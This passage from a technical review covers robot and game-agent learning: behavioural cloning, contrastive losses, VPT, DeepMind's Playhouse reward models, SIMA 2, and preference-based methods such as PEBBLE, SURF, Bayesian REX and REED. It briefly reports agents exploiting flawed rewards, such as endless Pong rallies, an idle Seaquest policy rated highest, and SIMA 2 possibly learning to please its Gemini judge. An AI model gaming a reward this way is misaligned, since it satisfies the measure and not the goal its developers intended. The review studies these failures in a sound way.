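Yang and Nachum found that continuing to train the encoder during cloning made the policy slightly worse, and Nair and colleagues froze R3M by design. More recent work reached the opposite conclusion. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, built CoRP, a policy with only 49 million parameters, and changed its encoder while keeping the action head the same. They measured success on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated robot-arm tasks:

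| Encoder | During cloning | Success % |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 vision transformer | trained | 97.0 |
| DINOv2 vision transformer | frozen | 77.2 |
| Vision transformer with random weights | trained | 78.1 |
| ResNet pretrained on labelled ImageNet photos | trained | 74.5 |
| ResNet with random weights | trained | 82.1 |

A policy using a frozen DINOv2, Meta's self-supervised image encoder, did no better than one whose encoder started with random weights and trained along with the policy. A small network predicting the robot's upcoming actions from the encoder's features explained 81% of the variation when the encoder had kept training and 24% when it was frozen, so general image features lacked much of the detail that control requires.

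The size of the demonstration set probably explains part of the disagreement. With ten trajectories, a trainable encoder can easily overfit to incidental details, whereas a larger set contains enough information to correct the features. The pretraining data matters too. Yang and Nachum's encoder was trained on data from the same simulated body, while DINOv2 was trained on general photographs, so its features needed more adaptation.

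### Policies that start from vision-language models

Many robot policies now start from a vision-language model, a network with billions of parameters pretrained on images and text. That pretraining often already includes contrastive learning. SigLIP2, for example, was trained to match images with captions. A robot developer therefore has less reason to pretrain an encoder from scratch, but may still want to adapt the one that comes with the model.

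CoRP suggests that a good encoder alone is enough for a fixed list of tasks. It scored 97.0% on LIBERO, about the same as the 96.9% for π0.5, a vision-language policy with 3.3 billion parameters. On RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, it scored 75.8%, compared with 88.7% for a policy pretrained on video. The tests didn't include unfamiliar instructions or objects, where a vision-language model should have its greatest advantage.

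DINOv2 learns to give similar outputs for different crops of an image without using negatives, so the study is also not direct evidence for contrastive pretraining. It doesn't include a vision transformer pretrained on labelled photos, so it can't separate the benefit of DINOv2's objective from that of pretraining in general.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a contrastive loss directly on GR00T N1.5, a large robot policy from Nvidia. They found that the features of its vision-language model grouped frames by the look of the kitchen instead of by what the arm was doing. Their loss, RS-CL, uses the robot's own position sensors to decide which frames should match:

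$$L=-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_i,\tilde z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\text{sim}(z_i,\tilde z_k)/\tau}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{-\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert q_i-q_k\rVert/\beta}}$$

In this formula, q is the gripper's position, rotation and opening, and z̃ is an altered version of the features z. Suppose a batch has three frames whose gripper states are at distances 0, 0.1 and 1.0 from that of the first frame. With β set to 0.5, the weights are 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. The second frame is almost as good a match as the first frame itself, even if it comes from a different kitchen, whereas plain InfoNCE would treat it as a negative.

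Kim and colleagues added this loss to cloning rather than using it beforehand, and gradually reduced its weight to zero. The results on RoboCasa-Kitchen, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, were:

| Loss added to cloning | 30 demonstrations, success % | 300 demonstrations, success % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 65.7 |
| Matching by time | 50.0 to 50.3 | not reported |
| Plain InfoNCE | not reported | 67.3 |
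| RS-CL | 53.0 | 69.7 |

Without a contrastive loss, ten times as many demonstrations added 17.5 points, or about 5.3 for each doubling. If that rate is steady, RS-CL's gain of 4 to 5 points is roughly what slightly less than twice as many demonstrations would add. On real-robot tasks, RS-CL raised success from 45.0% to 58.3%. On LIBERO, where the policy already scored 95.7%, it added only 0.7 points.

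Augmentation also complicates this result. RS-CL creates its altered features by hiding the features from one randomly chosen camera. Without this step, success with 300 demonstrations was 65.3%, slightly below the policy with no contrastive loss. The main ablation doesn't include a policy trained with one camera's features hidden but without the contrastive loss. In the 2022 experiments, comparing against this kind of baseline removed most of the benefit.

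Other researchers have moved in the same direction as Kim and colleagues. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists pretraining on large video collections as one of five uses of contrastive learning. The other four are aligning images with language, aligning human videos with robot actions, adding a contrastive loss to imitation learning, and contrasting correct action sequences with incorrect ones.

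### Turning video into demonstrations

Pretraining an encoder on video does not train the policy to choose actions. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) inferred the actions missing from the footage so that the whole policy could learn from video. They used Minecraft, a building and survival game, because people have posted thousands of hours of play online without recording their key presses.

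OpenAI's team first paid contractors to play while software recorded the keyboard and mouse. They used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates each action from the frames before and after it. A policy has to choose the action from the past alone:

$$\text{inverse dynamics: } p(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_T)\qquad\text{policy: } \pi(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left. Predicting that swing requires guessing what the player intends. The inverse dynamics model therefore needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings.

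The labelling model, trained on 1,962 hours of recorded play, identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. The team used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy with half a billion parameters to imitate the labelled actions. In later tests on a smaller set of videos, a labelling model trained on about 100 hours of recorded play, costing around $2,000, worked nearly as well. At that rate, each hour of paid play would be enough to label 700 hours of video.

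The cloned policy could chop wood and occasionally build a crafting table. It built 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Further cloning on recordings of contractors building houses made it produce 213 times as many crafting tables, and it began to make stone tools. Training on the same recordings from random weights gave far worse results. Longer pretraining kept increasing the gains from this second stage, even though the policy's performance without it had levelled off a third of the way through pretraining.

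Baker and colleagues didn't compare recovered actions with contrastive features, so VPT doesn't show which is better. VPT also depends on the people in the videos using the same controls as the policy. This is true in Minecraft, where players press the same keys as the agent, but not when a robot learns from video of a person folding a towel. R3M doesn't need the controls to match, and researchers can also use features learned from human video to compute rewards.

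### Pretraining for later reinforcement learning

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the policy to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. A randomly initialised policy earned almost no reward. A policy first trained by cloning on the 70,000 hours of video learned to mine iron ore but not to smelt it, probably because it almost never tried smelting. With additional cloning on videos of the early game, the policy learned to make the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts.

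The team also needed a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy, like the one in RLHF. Without it, the policy lost skills such as crafting a pickaxe while it was still learning to chop wood.

Cloning the house-building recordings improved the policy's crafting much more than cloning early-game videos did. In preliminary experiments, however, reinforcement learning worked better when it started from the policy trained on early-game videos. One possible reason is that the house-building recordings narrowed the range of actions the policy would try.

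*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of problem. Suppose a developer has five demonstrations from a demonstrator who passes an obstacle on the left 90% of the time and on the right 10%. There is a 59% chance that all five go left. A policy that copies the observed frequencies then never goes right, so reinforcement learning from its own attempts can't discover whether the right side is better.

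The paper measures this by coverage. A policy π covers the demonstrator β with parameter γ if, for every state s and action a:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ge\gamma\,\beta(a\mid s)$$

In the example, γ is zero. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a problem where, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy limited to the cloned actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's reward. Yet standard cloning is close to optimal if the only goal is performance before reinforcement learning.

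Their remedy is to imitate all the demonstrators who could plausibly have produced the data. For a small set of states and actions, with every possible demonstrator equally likely beforehand, averaging over them gives:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A}$$

T(s) is the number of times state s appears in the demonstrations, T(s,a) is the number of times the demonstrator took action a there, and A is the number of possible actions. After five demonstrations that all go left, the policy goes right with probability 1/7, or 14%. After 500 demonstrations, 50 of them to the right, the probability is 10.2%, close to the observed 10%. The policy therefore explores where data are scarce and imitates closely where they are plentiful. Adding the same randomness everywhere would disrupt movements it has already learned well.

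Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that their method covers the demonstrator's actions without making the pretrained policy worse than a standard clone. They adapt it to diffusion models, which generate continuous movements, and report that it makes reinforcement learning more efficient in simulation and on real robots.

Coverage also matters for best-of-N sampling, because a reward model can't select an action the policy never proposes. A policy with parameter γ may need 1/γ times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce a given action.

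## One network for cloning, contrastive learning and reward

Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind trained a series of agents in which one type of network learned to imitate people, to match images with instructions, and finally to predict human judgements of behaviour. The later agents act in the Playhouse, a simulated house with randomly arranged rooms, furniture and toys. One player, the setter, gives an instruction or asks a question. The policy learns to play the solver, who controls a virtual robot that can walk, carry objects and write short messages.

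For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team recorded pairs of people playing this game. The training set has 275,676 five-minute episodes, or about 23,000 hours. Setters often worked from a general prompt, such as to ask whether an object exists, and made up the details, so the team collected almost 779,000 different instructions.

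### Two losses on the same batch

The policy has 57 million parameters. An image encoder processes the solver's view, a transformer combines the result with the words of the instruction, and a memory network keeps track of what has happened so far. Separate output layers then choose movements and words. The first loss is ordinary behavioural cloning:

$$L_{\text{clone}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t})$$

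B is the number of recordings in the batch, a is the person's action at time t, and o is everything the solver has seen and read up to then.

The second loss is contrastive. A small extra network D estimates the probability that an image v and an instruction l come from the same recording:

$$L_{\text{match}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t}\Big[\log D(v_{n,t},l_{n,t})+\log\big(1-D(v_{n,t},l_{\text{shift}(n),t})\big)\Big]$$

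The mismatches come from shifting the instructions by one place, so each recording's images get the next recording's instruction, and the last recording's images get the first recording's instruction. Suppose an image shows a red robot in the solver's grip, and D gives a probability of 0.8 for "lift the red robot" and 0.3 for the next recording's "count the chairs". The loss is −log 0.8 − log 0.7, or 0.58. If D gave 0.5 for both, the loss would be 1.39.

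InfoNCE would instead compare each image with every instruction in the batch. A batch of 96 would need 9,216 passes through the transformer at each time step. Shifting by one needs 192, half of which are already needed for cloning. The team found that the matching loss slowed training by less than 1%.

Training applies the cloning and contrastive losses together, to the same batch, from the start. The contrastive objective is therefore not a pretraining stage for the cloned policy, and it uses no extra recordings. The finished policy later becomes the starting point for a reward model.

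Matching helps because the network learns little about what words mean from the cloning loss. In the Playhouse recordings, the players were idle 69% of the time on average, and the cloning loss weights a moment of idleness as heavily as the moment of grasping the right object. The matching loss gives the network something to learn about the instruction at every step, because the instruction stays in the policy's input until the setter writes a new one. This signal is sometimes wrong, since two recordings can have similar instructions, and the correct image may show nothing relevant before the solver finds the robot.

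### What matching added

People who played with the 2021 policy judged it successful in over 70% of interactions, which is 75% of the rate for human solvers. Removing the contrastive loss clearly lowered performance. Removing the loss also removed about a million of the 57 million parameters, too few to explain much of the drop.

The team had introduced the matching loss a year earlier, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), using a single simulated room. That paper shows where the extra losses help most:

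| Test | Cloning alone, success % | With extra losses, success % |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, judged by people | 20 | 37 |
| Lifting a named object | 13 | 55 |
| Naming an object's colour | 18 | 43 |
| Going to a named place | 35 | 47 |
| Counting objects | 27 | 34 |
| Putting one object near another | 14 | 19 |

The gains are largest where the policy mainly has to recognise an object from its name, and small where it also has to place the object, as one would expect from a loss that links words to images. However, the right-hand column also includes a second extra loss, which trained the network to tell whether, for example, a yellow duck was in view. The simulator supplied the answers, so we can't attribute the whole gain to matching alone.

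The 2021 policy no longer used the simulator's answers. When the team trained it on the older single-room recordings, it still beat the 2020 cloned policy with both extra losses by an average of 20% on the scripted tests. The answers were evidently not essential, although the 2021 policy also had a new design that chose eight movements at a time.

These gains look much larger than those Chen and colleagues found for contrastive losses in imitation learning. One likely reason is that an instruction names the object the solver should look for, which an altered copy of the image doesn't. Another possible reason is that the main comparisons don't include cloning on altered images as a baseline.

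The team had to measure success by having people watch or play, because the cloning loss predicts it poorly. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) ranked the team's policies by several measures and compared the rankings with live human ratings. The correlation was 0.46 for the cloning loss on held-out recordings, 0.64 for scripted tests, and 0.81 for a new test suite. In the new suite, a recording is replayed up to the instruction, the policy takes over, and people judge whether it succeeded. Rating a policy this way takes less than a sixth of the human time that live play does.

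### A new object and a new verb

The team also measured how many demonstrations the trained policy needed to learn a new object or verb. They added a drum, which had never appeared in the Playhouse, and continued training the policy on the original recordings mixed with new ones of people using the drum. The policy reached its best performance at lifting the drum and naming its colour with less than 12 hours of new play, or about 144 episodes. For a new verb, "to clear" a table or shelf, the policy went from being unable to do the task at all to near-optimal performance with about one hour of new play.

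These amounts are small compared with the original 23,000 hours, but the paper gives no comparable figures for a policy trained from scratch or one pretrained without the contrastive loss. The hours therefore show how quickly this policy learns, but not how much cloning and the contrastive loss each contribute to that speed.

The 2020 paper reports a better-controlled experiment. The team set aside 73,000 episodes whose instructions contained "put", "place" or "position", and trained policies on different fractions of them. A policy that also trained on all the other kinds of instruction did better with an eighth of these placing episodes than a policy trained only on the full 73,000. Training on other tasks therefore reduced the number of placing demonstrations needed at least eightfold. But the other tasks required hundreds of thousands of human demonstrations, so the reduction is useful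 only to a developer who already has them or wants to teach many skills.

### Turning the policy into a reward model

Cloning also copies people's clumsiness and mistakes. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) trained a reward model to improve on cloning. Raters watched one recording at a time and clicked wherever the solver made progress towards the goal, such as by picking up the right object, or moved away from it, such as by wandering into the wrong room. They didn't choose the better of two clips, as raters usually do, because two episodes in the Playhouse may take place in different houses and involve different requests.

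The reward model has the same design as the policy, and the team built it in three steps:

1. Copy the weights of the trained policy, including its encoder, transformer and memory.
2. Add a reward head that outputs one number, the utility U of the episode so far.
3. Train on the raters' marks while keeping the cloning and matching losses, with equal weight on all three.

Step 3 resembles the method of Askell and colleagues, who kept the next-token loss while training on forum votes. Cloning is the equivalent loss for behaviour, since it predicts a person's next action instead of the next word. DeepMind's team reports that both extra losses improved the reward model but doesn't say by how much.

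The closest published measurement comes from the 2020 paper, for a simpler model that predicted from a video and an instruction whether people had marked the episode a success. A whole-episode version of the matching loss improved the model's validation score by 3.38%. The score averaged accuracy on human play and on two earlier agents, and the best version reached about 76%.

### The inter-temporal Bradley–Terry loss

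The team calls its method for learning from the marks the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model. It applies the usual loss to two moments of the same episode. For an earlier moment 1 and a later moment 2, the loss depends on the marks between them:

$$L=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(U_2-U_1) & \text{only progress marks}\\ -\log\sigma(U_1-U_2) & \text{only regress marks}\\ C\,(U_2-U_1)^2 & \text{no marks}\end{cases}$$

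The method ignores pairs of moments that have both kinds of mark between them. The constant C sets how strongly the method keeps the utility level when nobody clicked.

Suppose the instruction is to put the orange duck on the shelf. The solver picks up the duck after 12 seconds, which a rater marks as progress, and drops it on the floor after 20 seconds, which the rater marks as regress. The reward model currently gives utilities of 0.2 at 5 seconds, 0.4 at 10 seconds, 1.0 at 15 seconds and 0.7 at 25 seconds:

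| Moments | Marks between them | Change in utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s and 10 s | none | +0.2 | 0.04 × C |
| 5 s and 15 s | progress | +0.8 | 0.37 |
| 10 s and 15 s | progress | +0.6 | 0.44 |
| 15 s and 25 s | regress | −0.3 | 0.55 |
| 5 s and 25 s | both | +0.5 | ignored |
| 10 s and 25 s | both | +0.3 | ignored |

Training on these pairs makes the utility rise more sharply when the solver picks up the duck, fall more sharply when it drops the duck, and stay flatter while it walks. Two clicks produce three comparisons here and would produce many more in a real recording, but they all repeat the same two judgements.

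Ignoring these pairs leaves some comparisons unresolved. For example, the marks don't show whether the solver is better off at 25 seconds than at the start, because a click doesn't record how much progress or damage the rater saw. The team acknowledges that every mark counts equally, which could make a policy short-sighted. The policy might avoid a step that raters usually mark as regress even when that step is the only way to reach the goal.

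The team also trained a head to predict the marks directly, classifying each moment as progress, regress or unmarked. A policy trained on those predictions did better than the cloned policy but significantly worse than one trained with the inter-temporal loss.

### Swapped instructions

Raters can mark only the behaviour they see, so the team added artificial failures to the reward model's training data. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, they created a negative example by replacing either the setter's instruction with one from another episode in the batch, or something the solver had written with another solver's words. For example, a solver that skilfully puts a duck on a shelf shouldn't earn a high score if the instruction is now to count the chairs.

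These examples require no human time, and they resemble the mismatches in the contrastive loss. Like the mismatched captions that Li and colleagues studied, they train the reward model to check whether behaviour fits the request, but they provide little information about whether the solver did the job well. The model has to learn that from the raters' marks.

### Training against the change in utility

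For reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t=U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)$$

In the duck example, the policy earns 0.2 for walking towards the duck, 0.6 for picking it up and −0.3 for dropping it. These rewards add up to 0.5, which is the final utility minus the initial utility. A policy therefore shouldn't gain by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same duck, if the utility falls each time by as much as it rose. But it could still gain somewhat, because the team discounted later rewards by 4% a step, which makes an early gain worth more than an equal loss later.

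Training with live human setters would have been too slow, so the team recreated the house from a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's actions while the policy acted freely. The replayed setter can't answer a question from the policy, so this method doesn't teach conversation. Training started from the cloned policy and kept both the cloning and matching losses. Only the part that decides when to speak needed an extra penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, probably because continued cloning kept the rest close to it.

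In live play, people judged the resulting policy successful 89% of the time, which is 93% of the rate for human solvers. It also finished tasks faster than the cloned policy. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate on a scripted test of placing one object next to another, where further cloning had stopped helping.

A 71-million-parameter policy trained this way beat a purely cloned policy with 165 million parameters on the scripted tests and on 162 scenarios people had designed to be difficult. So the feedback helped more than doubling the network's size would have. But the smaller policy benefited from a lot of extra human work, and a fairer comparison would spend the same hours collecting more demonstrations. The 2021 experiments had already found that more demonstrations improved the policy and that it probably still had too few.

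The learned reward was also more useful than a hand-written one. A policy trained on hand-written rewards for the six scripted tests did well on those tests but poorly on the 162 scenarios. The learned reward improved movement more than question answering, which the team lists as a problem for later work.

Finally, the team tested whether they could repeat the process on one task, building a tower. People asked the cloned policy to build towers in 55,000 episodes, and raters marked the recordings. The team trained a reward model and then a new policy, collected 66,000 episodes with the new policy, and repeated both training steps on the combined data. Each round produced a better policy, and the second policy scored higher than people did on a test suite for this task. At five minutes an episode, the two rounds amount to about 10,000 hours of play.

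### Five million marks

The project used 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 30,000 hours of recordings. It had about 30 times as many marks as Bai and colleagues had comparisons for Anthropic's assistant, although clicking once in a video takes less effort than comparing two replies. Copying the policy's weights into the reward model may well have reduced the number of labels needed, but the result still came from a very large number of them.

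The team didn't vary the number of marks with and without pretraining, so the published results can't show whether pretraining made most of the 5 million marks unnecessary or was itself unnecessary with that many marks.

Cloning probably also saved human effort by producing behaviour that people could usefully rate. According to the 2021 paper, people can't feasibly train a randomly behaving policy through feedback alone, because they would have to rate an enormous number of attempts. A policy that already picks up ducks and sometimes drops them gives the rater something to mark in every episode. This benefit would remain even if the reward model started from random weights.

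### What DeepMind's later agents do instead

DeepMind continued to add language losses to the cloning loss in *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition* (2022). That agent also learned to caption what it saw and to tell whether a caption matched an image.

Its next agents relied more on pretrained networks. SIMA (2024) follows short instructions in commercial video games. It uses pretrained image encoders but learned language from scratch, so it understands only words that appeared in its gameplay data. *SIMA 2* (2025) replaces the whole network with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model. The SIMA Team trained it on a mixture of human gameplay and Gemini's original training data, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The Playhouse is still one of the training environments.

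Models still needed demonstrations after general pretraining. Without gameplay training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the game tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to human performance in the games it had trained on.

The reward model changed more. To let SIMA 2 practise in a new game without human demonstrations, the team had another Gemini model score each attempt from 0 to 100 according to written criteria. They used a small set of human preference pairs to adjust the wording of those criteria instead of training a reward head. In the Viking survival game ASKA, the agent at first reached the success threshold on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it reached the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players.

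The Gemini judge supplied both the reward and these scores, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that judge scores highly. A separate test, in which people directed the agent through the game, is more convincing. A version that had practised on tasks set by Gemini progressed much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. The paper doesn't compare the Gemini judge with a reward model trained on marks like those from the Playhouse, so it's unclear how much accuracy the team lost by using so few human labels.

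## Reward heads in simulated control

The Playhouse results don't show how many labels pretraining saves. Researchers have measured this in simpler simulations by replacing the human rater with a scripted teacher, a program that has access to the task's true reward and picks whichever clip earned more. Because no person has to label the clips, researchers can easily repeat an experiment with 50, 500 and 5,000 labels. Most of the savings reported for simulated control were measured with scripted teachers.

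### The label counts to beat

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a policy and a reward model at the same time, both from random weights. Throughout training, people compared one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour.

The reward model scores every moment separately, and a clip's score is the sum over its moments:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t^A,a_t^A)-\sum_t r(s_t^B,a_t^B)\Big)$$

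Here s is the state (what the policy observes) and a is the action. Each Atari clip has 25 moments, so a single choice between two clips has to train the scores of 50 moments without showing which of them determined the choice.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing a pole, 700 human labels were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human labels each. With a scripted teacher, 3,300 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true score in BeamRider and Pong, but the method never matched it in Breakout or Space Invaders.

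Contractors needed three to five seconds for each of these labels. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing, and concluded that cutting labeling costs further was already bringing diminishing returns. That seems right for these tasks, but judging a real robot or an expert's work costs far more, and simulation is a cheap way to test methods meant for such cases.

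Christiano and colleagues also tried to choose better pairs for people to compare. They trained three reward models on different samples of the labels and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also found that when all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

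### PEBBLE: varied behaviour before the first question

In the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels went to clips of a policy with random weights. Such a policy mostly flails, so its clips are hard to judge and look much alike. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore pretrain the policy to reach varied states before anyone compares clips. During this stage, the reward for reaching a state s is:

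$$r(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

The state s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest to s among all the states visited so far. If a simulated robot has spent its time lying on the floor, another lying posture might be 0.1 away from its k-th neighbour and get a reward of −2.3, while a half-standing posture 2.0 away would get 0.7. After 10,000 steps with this reward, the first clips shown to the teacher contain a wider range of movements.

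The second change lets the policy reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen algorithms that learn mainly from recent attempts, because earlier scores go out of date as the reward model changes. PEBBLE stores all attempts and recomputes their rewards whenever the reward model changes.

With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A new implementation of the 2017 method performed worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, although it received at least as many labels as PEBBLE. On the four-legged robot, recomputing the rewards greatly improved performance, and the exploration stage improved it further. Exploration also improved the 2017 method on two of the three tasks.

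PEBBLE starts its reward model from random weights instead of pretraining it. It makes the compared clips differ in more ways, which improves coverage in the sense used in the theory for linear heads. Choosing the most uncertain pairs helped further on the four-legged robot but made no difference on the two easier bodies.

### SURF: pairs that nobody compared

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, keep PEBBLE's procedure and add unlabelled pairs to the reward model's training. The stored experience contains a practically unlimited supply of them:

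1. Train the reward model on the teacher's labels.
2. Sample about ten unlabelled pairs for each labelled one, and predict the teacher's choice.
3. If the predicted probability is above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks, treat the prediction as a label.
4. Crop both clips in each pair to the same random length, starting at different random points.
5. Train on the cropped pairs, both labelled and pseudo-labelled.

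The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on both kinds of pair, where τ is the threshold and λ, the weight of the pseudo-labels, was 1:

$$L=L_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[p>\tau]\,L_{\text{pseudo-labelled}}$$

A probability of 0.99 requires a score difference of 4.6. The loss on such a pair is only 0.01, so training on it unchanged would do very little. But if the cropped clips differ in score by 2.0, the probability drops to 0.88 and the loss rises to 0.13. The reward model then has to learn to prefer the same clip when it sees only part of each. In the two-legged walking task, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped on their own, and combining them worked best.

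Cropping relies on a person still preferring the same clip after a small shift or cut. This fails if, for example, the crop removes the last few frames, where the robot finishes opening a window. As with a language model's own labels, a high confidence threshold doesn't remove confident mistakes.

On a window-opening task, SURF used 400 labels to match a policy trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500. In two-legged walking, SURF was tested with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, and the gains were largest at 50 and 100. All of SURF's labels came from scripted teachers.

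### Bayesian REX: a distribution over reward heads

PEBBLE and SURF leave the reward model to learn its features from the labels. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, pretrain them. Their method, Bayesian REX, starts from 12 recorded Atari games ranked from worst to best, and trains an encoder on five tasks at once:

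- Inverse dynamics: predict the player's action from two successive frames, which requires following whatever the player controls.
- Forward dynamics: predict what happens next from the current frame and the action.
- Temporal distance: predict how many steps separate two frames of the same game, which encourages the encoder to measure long-term progress.
- Reconstruction: redraw the frame from its features.
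- Ranking: predict which of two excerpts comes from the higher-ranked recording.

The first four tasks need no labels, but the ranking task uses the same rankings that later train the reward head. Brown and colleagues then freeze the encoder, which gives 64 features φ(s) for each frame. The reward for a frame is a weighted sum of these, so the score of a whole recording τ is:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau} w^\top\phi(s)=w^\top\Phi_\tau,\qquad \Phi_\tau=\sum_{s\in\tau}\phi(s)$$

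The total Φ_τ doesn't depend on the weights w, so the encoder needs to process each recording only once. After that, scoring all 12 recordings with new weights takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, regardless of game length. If the encoder could change too, every new guess would require running the whole network on every frame again.

This speed is useful because 12 ranked recordings supply only 66 pairs, and many different weights fit them. Instead of choosing one set, Bayesian REX samples from all the plausible ones. The probability of the rankings for given weights is a product of Bradley–Terry terms, in which β expresses confidence in the labels:

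$$P(\text{rankings}\mid w)=\prod_{j\text{ ranked above }i}\sigma\big(\beta\,w^\top(\Phi_j-\Phi_i)\big)$$

The sampling works as follows:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Change them slightly at random and rescale them to length 1.
3. Calculate how probable the rankings are under the old and the new weights.
4. Accept the new weights if they make the rankings more probable. Otherwise accept them with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
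5. Record the current weights and repeat from step 2.

A laptop produced 100,000 reward samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations train a policy for each candidate reward, which would take over ten hours for a single sample in Atari.

Brown and colleagues also tested which pretraining tasks mattered. The table shows game scores for policies trained on the resulting rewards. Each figure is the better of two policies, one trained on the average of the sampled rewards and the other on the most probable reward:

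| Game | Best recording | Ranking task only | Self-supervised tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

The self-supervised features alone were enough in Breakout and Seaquest. In the other three games, they produced policies worse than the best recording, presumably because a linear head can't recover information that a frozen encoder has left out. Adding the self-supervised tasks to the ranking task clearly helped in Beam Rider but hurt in Space Invaders. The evidence for self-supervised features is therefore mixed, although freezing them clearly made sampling fast.

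The Breakout score of 393 is far higher than the 2017 method's score of about 50, which took thousands of labels. But the 12 recordings came from an agent partway through training on the true game score, and the rankings also came from that score. A developer without a true reward would have to find recordings of varied quality elsewhere.

The Atari experiments always used 12 recordings, so they don't show how performance depends on the number of labels. Brown and colleagues varied that number in small grid worlds, where the reward depended on four known features. The policy's average shortfall was about 1.8 with two ranked recordings, 0.4 with five, under 0.03 with ten and 0.006 with twenty. As the theory predicts, a head on four features needs few comparisons, though in this case the features did not have to be learned.

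### When the sampled rewards disagree

A distribution over rewards can also show where another label would be useful. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing scored zero but survived until the emulator's time limit of almost 100,000 steps. Its predicted reward averaged 102.5 over the samples, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players. But the predictions varied widely across samples, and their fifth percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that player.

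This warning failed in Seaquest, where the do-nothing policy had by far the highest predicted reward both on average and at the fifth percentile. Adding one ranked recording of a player doing nothing corrected the error. All the sampled heads share one encoder, so their predictions can't differ over anything the encoder leaves out. They can also share an error when none of the ranked recordings contradicts it.

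### REED: a reward model that predicts what happens next

Unlike Bayesian REX, which fixes its features before the policy starts learning, REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics) keeps training its features as the policy reaches new situations. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, tested REED mainly as an addition to PEBBLE.

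The reward network encodes the state and the action separately and combines them into one vector. One linear layer turns this vector into a reward, and another uses it to predict the features of the next state. Metcalf and colleagues expect this prediction task to help labels generalize better. Two different leg movements with the same outcome should get similar features, so a label about one also affects the reward for the other.

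With ŷ as the prediction and y as the next state's actual features, after small extra layers have compressed both, the two versions of the prediction loss are:

$$L_{\text{distil}}=-\cos(\hat y_{t+1},y_{t+1}),\qquad L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\hat y_{t+1},\,y_{t+1})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\hat y_k,\,y_{t+1})/\tau}}$$

The first only requires a close match. The second is a form of InfoNCE with a temperature τ of 0.005, so another prediction in the batch whose similarity is just 0.01 lower than the correct one's gets about a seventh as much weight.

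Training alternates between prediction and preferences:

1. Train the prediction loss on all the behaviour collected so far.
2. Choose pairs of clips on which three reward models disagree, and ask the teacher to compare them.
3. Train the reward on the comparisons.
4. Train the policy on the new reward, which produces new behaviour for step 1.

The method's first version, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), already put the prediction step before the questions, so that the network could select them using more information about the environment.

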